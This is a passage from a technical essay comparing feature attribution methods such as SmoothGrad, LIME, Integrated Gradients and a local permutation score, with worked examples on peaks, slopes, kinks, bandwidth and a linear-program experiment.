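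So the conjecture is true for smooth models, provided that the fit has no penalty and enough samples. It fails at the kink of a ReLU, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. C-LIME gives 0.5 there at every noise level, but the gradient does not exist.

The lack of a penalty matters more, because the LIME in the experiments of Busch and colleagues did have one. They fitted the line with ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the error and so pulls every coefficient towards zero. Agarwal and colleagues derived the resulting score:

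C-LIME with penalty = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

where I is the identity matrix. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every feature, this multiplies every score by σ²/(σ² + λ). As the noise shrinks with λ fixed, the factor goes to zero, and the scores go with it. Taken literally, then, the conjecture is false for ridge regression with a fixed penalty. Busch and colleagues noticed that their LIME scores faded at small perturbations and correctly blamed the penalty.

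Common software adds the penalty to a sum of errors over all samples, so λ in this formula is the chosen penalty divided by the number of samples. With a penalty of 1 and 5,000 samples, λ is 0.0002. For f(x) = 2x, the score is then 1.96 at a noise standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.67 at 0.01. All features' scores shrink by the same factor, which does not change their signs or rankings, so the faded maps still looked like Saliency.

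### LIME as most people run it

The standard LIME package differs from C-LIME in how it samples as well as in its penalty. For tabular data, it makes each perturbed copy by randomly picking one of the four default bins for each feature and then a value inside that bin. The copies therefore spread over the whole range of the training data, even when the user wants to study only a small region around the input.

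The package uses weights meant to restore locality. A copy that falls in different bins from the input on k features gets the weight exp(−k/(2ν²)), where ν is the bandwidth. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the default bandwidth as √(0.75d) for d features. At this setting, a copy in different bins on every feature still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, roughly half the weight of a copy that matches the input's bins on every feature.

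Reducing the bandwidth ν doesn't turn these scores into gradients. As ν approaches zero, only copies in exactly the same bins as the input keep any weight. Garreau and von Luxburg show that every coefficient then goes to zero, because there are no other copies to compare these with. The package also gives the same expected scores to any two inputs that share all their bins, even if their gradients differ.

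Weights alone would not invalidate the theorem. If both the noise and the distance weights are Gaussian and centred on the input, weighting the copies is equivalent to drawing them from a narrower Gaussian. In the cubic example, a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and a bandwidth of 0.5 give an effective variance of 0.125, and the fitted slope drops from 0.75 to 0.375. SmoothGrad gives the same slope with that narrower noise. Because users need to know which weights produced a score, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that studies report how they perturbed the input.

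The ridge penalty rarely matters in the package's normal use. With 5,000 samples, Garreau and von Luxburg could not distinguish results under the default penalty of 1 from results with no penalty, but they saw clear shrinkage when they raised it to 1,000. Their samples were spread over the data, so this result doesn't show that the default penalty is negligible when samples are very close to the input.

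Replacing LIME with SmoothGrad makes little difference in some applications. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) tested an algorithm for finding changes that would reverse an unfavourable decision. The algorithm needs a linear approximation of the model, and using SmoothGrad instead of LIME to produce it barely affected the cost of the recommended changes. This is only indirect evidence that the two methods are equivalent, because the experiment compared those costs and not the two sets of scores.

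### How many samples each method needs

The theorem concerns averages over infinitely many noisy copies. Agarwal and colleagues also worked out how many copies n are enough to bring the scores within a distance ε of those averages, with probability at least 1 − δ. For SmoothGrad, the condition is

n ≥ C (G/ε)² ln(d/δ)

where d is the number of features, G is the largest size the gradient can reach and C is an unspecified constant. For C-LIME, with outputs between −1 and 1, it is

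n ≥ C d ln(d/δ) / min(εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)²

where ‖x‖ is the input's distance from the origin. The constants differ and the paper doesn't give them, so the formulas show only how the requirement grows. Going from 10 to 100 features with δ = 0.05 multiplies SmoothGrad's requirement by about 1.4 and C-LIME's by about 14. Halving the error ε quadruples SmoothGrad's requirement. It does the same to C-LIME's when one of the terms containing ε is the smallest in the denominator.

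Oddly, the number of samples C-LIME's formula requires grows without limit as the input approaches the origin or as the noise shrinks. The dependence on the origin arises because the proof writes the regression without an intercept. With an intercept, moving the zero point of a scale doesn't change the line's slope.

The experiments contradict that second prediction. Agarwal and colleagues trained small neural networks on three classification tasks, which were a simulated task with two features, predicting the bankruptcy of Polish companies from 15 features, and predicting online purchases from 11. With a noise variance of 1, the average distance between the SmoothGrad and C-LIME scores was small by about 100 perturbations on all three tasks. On the bankruptcy data, they also tried variances of 0.1 and 0.01, and the methods converged faster with less noise. Agarwal and colleagues suspect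 that the mismatch arises because their analysis covers the worst case.

Less noise should help because the model's outputs contain no measurement error, so only curvature can distort the fit, and a smooth function is closer to straight over shorter distances. If the function is exactly straight, d + 1 suitably placed copies give the right slopes however close together they are.

Agarwal and colleagues standardised the real-world features, so noise with a variance of 1 spreads as widely as the data. Their results with 100 perturbations show that C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree with each other at that scale, but not that either agrees with the gradient at the input.

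SmoothGrad was more stable than C-LIME. The researchers moved each test input slightly in ten random directions and recorded the largest change in its scores. SmoothGrad's changes levelled off by about 200 perturbations, closer to zero than C-LIME's. In theory, both methods become less stable as the noise (σ) shrinks, because the limit on how fast the average score can change between inputs is proportional to 1/σ. (The paper gives this limit as G/(2σ), but it should be G/σ. For |x|, whose gradient never exceeds 1 in size, G is 1 and the score changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at zero, which exceeds the paper's limit.) Reducing the noise to get closer to the gradient therefore also makes scores vary more between similar inputs.

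### When bins and bandwidth decide the sign

Binning can reverse the sign of a score even when the model is linear. Suppose the model is f(x) = 2x and the training data are spread evenly from −10 to 10. For a linear model, the LIME package's expected score is the slope times the average difference between the mean of the input's bin and the means of the other bins.

| Input | Number of bins | Slope | Expected LIME score |
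|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 | +6.7 |
| −0.1 | 4 | 2 | −6.7 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

With four bins, the coefficient's sign shows whether the input is in the upper or lower half of the data. With five, the input is in the middle bin, and the differences on either side cancel. When Garreau and von Luxburg tested this with ten features, moving from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero, regardless of the model's weights.

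The package's bandwidth affects these scores for non-linear models but not for linear ones. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regressor, a type of non-linear model, on wine data and explained one prediction. As they varied the bandwidth, the third feature's coefficient changed sign. They call this worrying because a user would draw opposite conclusions from the same model and input, depending on the bandwidth.

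*Explaining the Explainer* studied a version of LIME that weights copies by their straight-line distance from the input. In this version, the bandwidth affects the scores for linear models too. For the model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, which ignored eight other features, LIME gave x₁ and x₂ scores of about 11.4 and −4.1 at a bandwidth of 1. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the score for x₂ was zero, although the model's slope for x₂ was still −10.

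The formula they derived shows how the bandwidth can reverse the sign of LIME's coefficient. The coefficient compares the model's output on copies inside the input's bin with its output on copies outside it. The weighted copies cluster around a point that moves from the input toward the training mean as the bandwidth grows. If that point crosses the middle of the bin, the coefficient changes sign. For f(x) = 2x, with training data of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and an input of 0.5, the bin runs from 0 to 0.67. Their formula gives a score of +0.25 at a bandwidth of 1 and −0.23 at a bandwidth of 0.5. The sign changes at a bandwidth of about 0.70, although the slope of f is +2 throughout.

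They advise using a large bandwidth and consider the package's default satisfactory. A large bandwidth makes the sign more stable, but it also determines what the sign means. At a very large bandwidth, the coefficient is proportional to the average output in the input's bin minus the overall average output. A positive score then means only that values in that bin go with above-average outputs.

### When the noise level decides the sign

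SmoothGrad has no bins, but its sign can also depend on a setting. Consider a long wave with a small ripple on top:

f(x) = sin(x) − 0.2 sin(10x)

At x = 0 the long wave has a slope of 1 and the ripple has a slope of −2, so the gradient is −1. Averaging over added noise removes the ripple.

| Noise standard deviation | SmoothGrad | Root mean squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | −1.00 | 1.00 |
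| 0.1 | −0.22 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | +0.71 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | +0.88 | 1.67 |

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe this behaviour by treating the output, as a function of one pixel's value, as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Taking the gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency, so a ripple a fifth as high as the long wave can have twice its slope. Averaging over noise mostly removes the fast waves, so the noise level determines the range of frequencies that the score reflects.

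They proved that the sign of the averaged gradient in Integrated Gradients can change with the perturbation scale, which is how far the path extends from the input towards the baseline. The proof uses a single wave, and they report that sign changes also occur with other kinds of perturbation. They also conclude that a score that changes sign as the scale varies continuously must be zero at some scale in between, where an important feature would look irrelevant, and that scores from several scales can cancel when added up.

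They conclude that a negative gradient does not necessarily mean a negative contribution, and that squared gradients, which can't cancel, are usually the better choice. They also object that averaging gradients over symmetric noise captures only the part of the function that changes in opposite ways on the two sides of the input. The averaging misses any part that changes the same way on both sides, as at a peak, even though that part may matter to the prediction.

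This argument is good if the goal is to measure how much a feature matters, but much weaker if the goal is to learn which way the output moves. In the ripple example, both signs are correct, because a tiny increase in x lowers the output and a larger one raises it. The sign should therefore be reported with the noise level, but squaring discards the sign.

Squaring also gives more weight to the ripple. At a noise level of 0.5, the ripple accounts for 2.00 of the mean squared gradient of 2.80, despite having almost no effect on the averaged slope. The formula Mehrpanah and colleagues give for squared gradients implies that noise should suppress fast waves here as well, but their derivation in effect smooths the gradient before squaring it. The method squares the gradient first, so the ripple doesn't average out and noise doesn't suppress it.

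Squared scores can rank features differently when the noise level changes. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂³ with both features at zero, the mean squared gradient is always 1 for x₁ and is 27σ⁴ for x₂, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. When σ is 0.1, x₂ scores 0.003 and ranks below x₁, but when σ is 0.5, it scores 1.69 and ranks first.

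## What cancels on slopes, peaks and valleys

Suppose a feature moves up by some amount and then, from the same starting point, down by the same amount. Half the difference between the two output changes is the part that depends on direction, and half their sum is the part the two moves have in common. A fitted slope depends only on the first part and the mean output change only on the second, so one score can be zero where the other is large.

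### Splitting the output change

Let x be the feature's value and d a random perturbation. The perturbations are symmetric, so +0.3 is as likely as −0.3, and likewise for every other size. Their mean is then zero, and s² stands for their variance. The two parts of the output change are

odd(d) = [ f(x + d) − f(x − d) ] / 2

even(d) = [ f(x + d) + f(x − d) ] / 2 − f(x)

The odd and even parts add up to f(x + d) − f(x), the whole output change for a step of d. Reversing the step flips the sign of the odd part but not of the even part, so the output change for a step of −d is even(d) − odd(d).

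If x can be any number, the bank's curve x(4 − x) has an output of 3 at x = 1. A step of +0.5 raises the output to 3.75, a change of +0.75, and a step of −0.5 lowers it to 1.75, a change of −1.25. The odd part is (0.75 + 1.25)/2 = 1 and the even part is (0.75 − 1.25)/2 = −0.25. Together they give back the two changes, 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and −1 − 0.25 = −1.25.

The split works for any function. If f is also smooth, its Taylor series separates into the same two parts:

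odd(d) = f′(x)d + f‴(x)d³/6 + …

even(d) = f″(x)d²/2 + f⁗(x)d⁴/24 + …

The slope f′ appears only in the odd part. The even part starts with the curvature f″, which is negative where the graph bends downwards, as at a peak.

### What remains after averaging

The mean output change adds up the changes as they are. The odd part at +d cancels the odd part at −d, so only the even part remains:

mean output change = mean of even(d) ≈ f″(x)s²/2

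Busch and colleagues subtract the new output from the original, so the expected value of their local feature permutation score is about −f″(x)s²/2, which does not include the slope.

A directed score multiplies each output change by its step before averaging. Now the even part cancels, because d × even(d) changes sign with d, while d × odd(d) does not. Dividing by the variance gives

mean of [ d × odd(d) ] / s² ≈ f′(x) + f‴(x) × (mean of d⁴) / (6s²)

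For one feature, this is the covariance formula that Agarwal and colleagues derived for C-LIME and SmoothGrad. With Gaussian noise, the mean of d⁴ is 3s⁴, so the error is about f‴(x)s²/2 and shrinks with the variance. *Stochastic Variational Optimization* (2018) similarly shows that a gradient estimate based on the differences f(x + d) − f(x − d) equals the true gradient plus an error proportional to the variance.

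Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) worked out the whole series for SmoothGrad in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*. It consists of the gradient plus the gradient's even-order derivatives, each multiplied by a power of the noise level. With one feature, the gradient's even-order derivatives are the odd-order derivatives of f from the third onward, so the even part contributes nothing.

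Their conclusion that SmoothGrad doesn't smooth the gradient seems wrong. They based it on the series having no separate smoothing term, but the series as a whole is the smoothing. For instance, the ripple −0.2 sin(10x) has a slope of −2 at zero. At a noise level of 0.2, its series is −2 × (1 − 2 + 2 − 1.33 + …), which equals −2 × e⁻², or about −0.27, so most of the ripple's slope is gone.

The mean square keeps both parts. Squaring odd(d) + even(d) produces a cross term, 2 × odd(d) × even(d), which changes sign with d and so averages to zero. What remains is

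mean squared change = mean of odd(d)² + mean of even(d)²

*DiffImaginE* (2026), a paper on verifying entity types with diffusion models, proves a lemma that the even and odd parts of any function have zero covariance under symmetric noise. For small perturbations, the mean square is roughly f′(x)²s², and at a peak, where f′ is zero, it falls to f″(x)² × (mean of d⁴)/4.

Over one pair of steps, +d and −d, the mean absolute change equals the larger of |odd(d)| and |even(d)|. On most of a smooth curve the odd part is larger, because it shrinks in proportion to the step, while the even part shrinks in proportion to the step squared. The mean absolute change therefore measures the size of the slope nearly everywhere, but measures curvature close to a peak or valley.

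### Three cases

The table uses only two perturbations, +0.5 and −0.5. The score in the third column is the original output minus the perturbed output, averaged over both perturbations.

| Function and input | Outputs at x − 0.5, x, x + 0.5 | Original minus perturbed | Slope | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(4 − x) at x = 2, the peak | 3.75, 4, 3.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| x(4 − x) at x = 1, the rising side | 1.75, 3, 3.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
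| 2x at x = 1, or anywhere else | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The odd part is zero at the peak, and the even part is zero on the straight line. The rising side of the curve has both parts, but its mean absolute change equals the odd part, so it has the same mean absolute change as the line. Their mean squares differ only slightly, at 1.0625 for the rising side and 1 for the line.

A valley reverses only the sign in the third column. The curve x(x − 4) at x = 2 has outputs of −3.75, −4 and −3.75, which give −0.25 in that column, a slope of 0 and a mean absolute change of 0.25.

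### Which score cancels at a maximum?

At a maximum, the changes on the two sides cancel in the directed score, not in the perturbation score. A line fitted through the three points of the peak is level because the rise before the peak offsets the fall after it. The perturbation score averages the changes from the peak to each side, and since both are drops of 0.25, their average is also a drop of 0.25.

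Busch and colleagues point out that LIME and the gradient give scores at or near zero at a maximum, while the permutation score measures the average fall in output. They suggest that one might well prefer the permutation score there, which is reasonable if the question is whether the feature's present value matters. The score of 0.25 correctly shows that moving the feature lowers the output on average, and at this peak a move in either direction lowers it.

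The positive score of 0.25 does not show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. On the curve x(4 − x), the score is 0.25 at x = 1, 2 and 3, where the slopes are +2, 0 and −2. A small increase in the feature would raise the output at x = 1 and lower it at x = 2 and x = 3.

Readers can also misread the directed score by taking a slope of zero as proof that the feature is irrelevant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists an axiom that a feature the model never uses must get a score of zero. The gradient satisfies this axiom, but a feature the model does use can also have a slope of zero, at a peak, in a valley or on a plateau.

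The survey also lists a stricter axiom, which requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the input differs from its baseline only in that feature and the outputs differ. The raw gradient violates this axiom at the peak. The output rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 4 at the input x = 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0. The survey nevertheless gives the raw gradient as an example of a method that can satisfy the axiom.

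The undirected score doesn't help on a plateau either. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) describes gradients as simulated infinitesimal perturbations, and describes the problem that Integrated Gradients addresses as the small gradients of saturated units, whose output has levelled off. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat around x = 2, so steps of ±0.5 leave the output unchanged and every local score is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0.

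A user who has both the slope and the permutation score can at least tell a peak from a valley. When the slope is zero, a positive score suggests a peak and a negative score suggests a valley. This is the second-derivative test with finite steps.

### What cancels on a steady slope

The undirected mean cancels on a straight line, so the model 2x has an expected permutation score of zero everywhere. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this.

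Like the permutation score, VarGrad gives a steady slope a score of zero, even though it computes gradients. It adds noise to the input many times and reports the variance of the resulting gradients. Seo and colleagues found that its series expansion contains only higher-order derivatives, with no term for the gradient at the input itself. On the line 2x, every noisy copy has a slope of 2, so the variance is zero. On x(4 − x), the slope at a point a is 4 − 2a, so noise with standard deviation s gives a variance of 4s² everywhere on the curve, including the peak.

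Busch and colleagues describe the permutation score as focusing on local minima and maxima. This could be worded more carefully, since by the formula the score follows curvature, and a graph can also bend downwards away from a peak. On x(4 − x) the curvature is −2 everywhere, so the score can't pick out the peak. It picks out peaks and valleys clearly when a function is nearly straight everywhere else.

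The size of the perturbation can also change the sign of the score. The function x⁴ − x² has a small peak at zero, with a valley on each side and higher ground beyond. Steps of ±0.5 land in the valleys and give a score of +0.19, while steps of ±1.5 reach the higher ground and give −2.8. The fitted slope is zero in both cases. Both scores are correct averages for their neighbourhoods, but a user who wanted to know about the small peak would get the wrong sign from the larger steps.

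### Ten random draws

The straight line scores zero in the table because every step up is paired with an equal step down. If the steps are instead ten random draws, uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 (a variance of 1/12), the score on the line 2x has a standard error of about 0.18.

The expected score at the peak of x(4 − x) is the average of d², or 0.083, which is less than half the noise on the line. A point on the line will score further from zero than 0.083 about 65% of the time, and higher than the peak about a third of the time. Reducing the line's standard error to half the peak's expected score would take about 190 draws.

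Wider perturbations make the curvature easier to detect. If the draws are uniform between −h and h, the noise from the slope grows in proportion to h, while the expected score from the curvature grows in proportion to h². Doubling h therefore doubles the expected score relative to the noise, as long as the curvature stays about the same over the wider range.

The noise is also informative, because it comes mainly from the slope. Each result on a slope is roughly −f′(x) × d, whose standard deviation is |f′(x)| × s. Dividing the spread of the individual results by s therefore recovers the size of the slope:

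| Function and input | Spread of single results | Spread divided by s | True size of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.577 | 2.00 | 2 |
| x(4 − x) at x = 1 | 0.582 | 2.02 | 2 |
| x(4 − x) at x = 2 | 0.075 | 0.26 | 0 |

With only ten results, the estimate of 2 on the line would typically be off by about 16%. The estimate can't show whether the line slopes up or down, because the results for 2x and −2x are equally spread out.

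The speckle in the maps of Busch and colleagues follows the same rule, since averages of ten results at neighbouring points still scatter by |f′(x)| × s/√10. A feature that the model ignores produces no speckle, because swapping its value never changes the output. So a clean white region and a speckled one can both have an expected score of zero, even though the model is responding to the feature in the speckled region.

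Directed scores have the opposite weakness, because the even part can add noise to them. A least-squares line through ten random draws at the peak has an expected slope of zero but a standard error of roughly 0.1. On the line 2x, the same fit gives a slope of exactly 2 for any ten different draws.

### Mirrored draws

Using each random step twice, once with each sign, removes the slope noise with little extra computation. Statisticians call this antithetic sampling. Owen (2008) explains in *Local Antithetic Sampling with Scrambled Nets* that averaging a function over mirrored pairs of points gives its exact mean if the function is linear, and can greatly reduce the error if it is nearly linear. He also warns that ordinary antithetic sampling increases the error for some functions.

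*A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) explains both effects with the split into odd and even parts. Mirroring eliminates the variance of the odd part but, for a fixed number of model runs, doubles the variance of the even part, because half as many draws are independent. Mirroring therefore reduces the total variance only if the odd part varies more than the even part. The table compares ten independent perturbations with five mirrored pairs, for d uniform between −0.5 and 0.5.

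| Function and input | Expected score | Standard error, ten independent draws | Standard error, five mirrored pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| x(4 − x) at x = 1 | 0.083 | 0.18 | 0.033 |
| x(4 − x) at x = 2 | 0.083 | 0.024 | 0.033 |

The gain everywhere else more than makes up for the small loss at the peak. For a local permutation score, five mirrored pairs look like a better use of ten model runs than ten independent neighbours.

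Mirroring would also remove the speckle and the accidental information it contains about the size of the slope. But the pairs contain that information in a better form. Half the difference within each pair is the odd part, and dividing it by the step gives the slope with its sign.

Other fields already use mirrored differences. *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement* (2025) improves a decision-making policy by randomly perturbing its parameters in mirrored pairs, and notes that the pairing cancels the even-order terms and reduces the variance. At the peak of x(4 − x), every mirrored difference is zero, so the noise of 0.1 in the fitted slope disappears.

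### Kinks

The approximations with f′ and f″ assume a smooth function, but many neural networks aren't smooth. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable, and defend their use of derivatives by arguing that networks can approximate any smooth function, though this doesn't make a particular network smooth. A network built from ReLUs consists of straight pieces joined at kinks, so its curvature is zero almost everywhere. Its mean output change can differ from zero only if the perturbations reach a kink.

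The odd and even parts still exist at a kink. If the slope is a on the left and b on the right, then

odd(d) = (a + b)d/2 and even(d) = (b − a)|d|/2

A directed score is the average of the slopes on either side of a point. The mean output change is half the difference between those slopes, multiplied by the average step size. At the peak of −|x| at zero, the slope is +1 on the left and −1 on the right, so the directed score is 0, while the permutation score is the average step size.

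As perturbations get smaller, the permutation score shrinks more slowly at a kink than at a rounded peak. With perturbations of up to 0.5, the sharp peak scores 0.25 and the peak of x(4 − x) scores 0.083. With perturbations of up to 0.05, they score 0.025 and 0.0008. The ratio rises from 3 to 30, so kinks stand out more against rounded peaks when perturbations are small.

### Jumps

A model that outputs 1 when x is at least 0, and 0 otherwise, is flat on both sides of the jump. At x = 0.1, a step of −0.5 crosses the jump and lowers the output by 1, while a step of +0.5 leaves it unchanged. The permutation score is the average of these two drops, +0.5. At x = −0.1, the step of +0.5 raises the output by 1 and the other step leaves it unchanged, so the score is −0.5. The model has no peak or valley, but these scores have the same signs as those of a peak next to a valley.

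The slope calculated from the pair is 1 for steps of ±0.5 and 2.5 for steps of ±0.2. It keeps growing as the steps shrink, then drops to zero once they are too small to reach the jump. Busch and colleagues likewise note that LIME's scores at a discontinuity get steeper with smaller perturbations. Near a jump, the slope's magnitude depends more on step size than on the model, although its sign still shows which side is higher.

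### Asymmetric perturbations

If steps up and steps down are not equally likely, the odd part no longer averages to zero, and the slope contributes to the undirected score. On the line 2x, perturbations spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75 have a mean of 0.25 and give a mean output change of 0.5. This imbalance can easily occur at the edge of a feature's range. For example, a pixel at full brightness can only get darker, and the number of accounts an applicant holds can't fall below zero.

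Permutation across a whole dataset is asymmetric for nearly every input, because the replacement values centre on the data average rather than the input. For the model 2x, the original output minus the average output after shuffling is 2 × (x − data average), which is what occlusion would give with the data average as its baseline. The same subtraction therefore measures curvature when the replacement values surround the input symmetrically, but behaves like a baseline method when they come from the dataset.

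Perturbations with a mean of zero can still distort directed scores. Suppose d is +1 a third of the time and −0.5 otherwise. Its mean is zero, so the mean output change for the line 2x is still zero. But at the peak of x(4 − x), the fitted slope is −0.5, because the positive steps are longer and lower the output more. The cross term in the mean square is also no longer zero.

### Interactions

Everything above concerns changing one feature while holding the others fixed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses the model x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) to show how an interaction affects a baseline method. Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½ if the baseline is (0, 0), but gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 if the baseline is (1, 0), because only the second feature then differs from its baseline value.

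The local scores fail on the same model at the input (0, 0). Moving either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the slope, mean output change, mean absolute change and mean squared change are all zero for both features. Moving both up by 0.5 raises the output by 0.25. LIME moves both features together, but its expected coefficients are also zero here if the perturbations are independent, because a move up in one feature raises the output only half the time. A mean absolute change for the pair of features would detect their joint effect but couldn't divide it between them.

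Single-feature scores can also suggest a valley where there is none. For the model x₁² + x₂² − 3x₁x₂ at (0, 0), moving either feature by 0.5 in either direction raises the output by 0.25. Both slopes are zero and both permutation scores are negative, as they would be at a minimum. But raising both features by 0.5 lowers the output by 0.25.

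## The linear-program experiment on four attribution methods

Busch and colleagues introduced the term Directedness in a study of linear programs. Solving a linear program means choosing non-negative values for several variables to maximize a weighted sum of them, such as total profit. Each constraint puts an upper limit on another weighted sum of the variables, such as hours worked.

When a linear program has two variables, each candidate solution is a point in the plane, and the feasible points, those that satisfy all the constraints, form a polygon. Researchers can compute a score at each point, plot the scores as a coloured map and compare the map with the polygon's known edges and corners. They can't do this with an image classifier, because nobody knows in advance where its output peaks.

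### Five encodings of one program

An attribution method explains the output of a function, so Busch and colleagues kept the program fixed and wrote five functions, called encodings, that each assign a number to every point. The features are the point's coordinates.

The table shows the encodings applied to a small made-up program that maximizes the gain x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4 and 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. Its best solution is the corner at (4/3, 4/3).

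| Encoding | Output | At (1, 1), feasible | At the best corner | At (2, 2), infeasible | Peak or valley on the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 1 if feasible, 0 if not | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Gain with penalty | The gain, reduced outside the polygon | 2 | 2.67 | 1.33 | Yes |
| Boundary distance | Smallest gap between a limit and the amount used | 1 | 0 | −2 | No |
| Absolute boundary distance | The same without its sign | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
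| Vertex distance | Distance to the nearest corner | 0.47 | 0 | 0.94 | Yes |

For an infeasible point, the gain with penalty is the gain at the nearest feasible point, reduced according to the distance between the two. The nearest feasible point to (2, 2) is the best corner, which is 1.89 from the origin. The point (2, 2) is 0.94 beyond the corner, half the corner's distance from the origin, so its gain with penalty is half the corner's gain.

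"Boundary distance" is a slightly misleading name, because the gap is measured in the constraint's units. At (1, 1) the gap is 1, but the nearest edge is 0.45 away. Doubling every number in both constraints would leave the polygon unchanged but double all the slopes of this encoding.

For each encoding, Busch and colleagues trained a seven-layer neural network on 100,000 random points, about half of them feasible. They used Captum to apply Integrated Gradients, Saliency, LIME and their local permutation score to the networks. Integrated Gradients used the origin as its baseline, and LIME and the permutation score perturbed each point by up to a chosen maximum. The maps are 100 by 73 pixels and show positive scores in blue and negative scores in red.

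### Edges, corners and slopes

The absolute boundary distance is lowest at the polygon's edge and rises on both sides. Saliency was zero along the edge and rose to its full size within a narrow strip on each side. LIME gave similar results when its perturbations were small. The permutation score was instead most pronounced at the edge, where it was negative, indicating a minimum.

On steady slopes the pattern reversed, with clear scores from Saliency and LIME and only speckle from the permutation score.

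The point (1, 1.5), on the boundary of the small program's first constraint, is a numerical example of both patterns. The scores below come from moving one variable at a time up and down by 0.1. The permutation score is the original output minus the average output after these moves.

| Encoding at (1, 1.5) | Slopes for x₁ and x₂ | Sum | Permutation scores for x₁ and x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
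| Boundary distance | −1, −2 | −3 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Absolute boundary distance | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.1, −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Gain with penalty | +0.39, −0.22 | +0.17 | +0.06, +0.12 | +0.18 |

The study's main maps colour each point by the sum of its two scores. In the last row, the summed slope of +0.17 would look almost white next to the interior of the polygon, where the slopes are +1 and +1, even though neither feature's slope is close to zero. The two slopes point towards more x₁ and less x₂, the direction along the edge to the best corner. Busch and colleagues' claim that Saliency gives no attribution at local extremes therefore holds for each feature with the absolute boundary distance, but along most of the gain encoding's ridge it holds at best for the sum.

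The appendix maps the two features separately, but only for the vertex distance. A feature's Saliency score is negative where increasing the feature moves the point closer to the nearest corner and positive where it moves the point further away. White lines, where the score is zero, run out from the corners. At a point level with its nearest corner, for example, the vertical feature's score is zero because moving slightly up or down barely changes the distance, while the horizontal feature's score is not zero. The summed map can hide these lines, and it can also have other white areas where two nonzero scores cancel.

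In the vertex-distance maps, the permutation score is negative around each corner because a random move away from a corner raises the distance. The score is positive along the line halfway between the two nearest corners, where a move to either side brings the point closer to one of them. This line is steep, so the horizontal feature scores higher on it than the vertical feature. None of the other methods' scores peak along this line.

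The permutation score should also pick up bends that are neither peaks nor valleys. In the small program, both constraints have a gap of 1 at (1, 1), and the output bends there because a different constraint becomes the tighter one. The plain boundary distance is 1.1 when x₁ is lowered by 0.1 and 0.8 when it is raised by 0.1, so the score is +0.05 even though the distance falls throughout as x₁ rises.

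The feasibility encoding is flat everywhere except for a jump at the edge. Saliency scores were extreme in a thin band at that edge, where the network had learned a steep slope instead of a jump. LIME's scores were also large near the edge. Larger perturbations blurred LIME's maps on all the encodings but made its scores less sensitive to the network's errors.

Summed maps are useless for judging Integrated Gradients. Its scores satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to the output minus the baseline output, so the map is the encoding shifted by a constant. Any method with this property would produce the same map, however it divided the total between the features.

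### How the study defines its two properties

A method has Directedness if its scores record the direction of a feature's effect, whether the feature increases by a tiny amount or over a larger interval. Neighborhoodness is a matter of degree and describes how large a region around the input the method considers. The two properties are independent because a method can record or ignore direction over a region of any size.

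The study classified the four methods as follows:

| Property | Integrated Gradients | Saliency | Local feature permutation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses gradients | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Uses perturbations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | Yes | No | No | No |
| Randomness | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neighborhoodness | Cross | Two ticks | One tick | One tick |
| Directedness | No | Yes | No | Yes |

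The ticks for Neighborhoodness are confusing. Saliency has the most because it considers the smallest region, yet the text describes it as having "a very small Neighborhoodness". It is safer to say that Saliency is the most local of the four methods and Integrated Gradients the least, because the path from its baseline can be long. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes these two cases more clearly by treating the perturbation distribution, which determines what counts as local, and the reference point as separate choices.

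Directedness is the only property that groups Saliency with LIME and separates both from the permutation score. How the methods are computed does not produce this grouping, because Saliency and LIME differ in their use of gradients, perturbations and randomness, while LIME matches the permutation score on all three.

### Why Integrated Gradients counts as undirected

Integrated Gradients is undirected because its score compares the feature with a baseline. For example, the point (0, 2.1) in the small program is just above the corner at (0, 2). The study omits the origin from the list of corners, so the vertex distance is 1.89 at the baseline (0, 0) and 0.1 at this point. Only x₂ differs from the baseline, so it receives the whole difference, −1.79. But the slope at this point is +1, because increasing x₂ moves the point further from the corner.

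The experiment's maps support this classification less strongly than they could. Every point has non-negative coordinates and the baseline is the origin, so no feature is ever below its baseline, and the sign of an Integrated Gradients score is the sign of the average slope along the path. The classification is still right, although someone could argue that this sign gives direction "over a larger interval", which the definition allows. The path covers the values between the baseline and the input, and the effect of increasing the feature further is a separate matter. If the baseline had been above and to the right of the polygon, many scores would have had the opposite sign to the slope, making the problem much more visible.

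Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem supports this classification. It applies even to infinitesimal changes, because the model's behaviour at a distant baseline still affects the scores.

### Five variables

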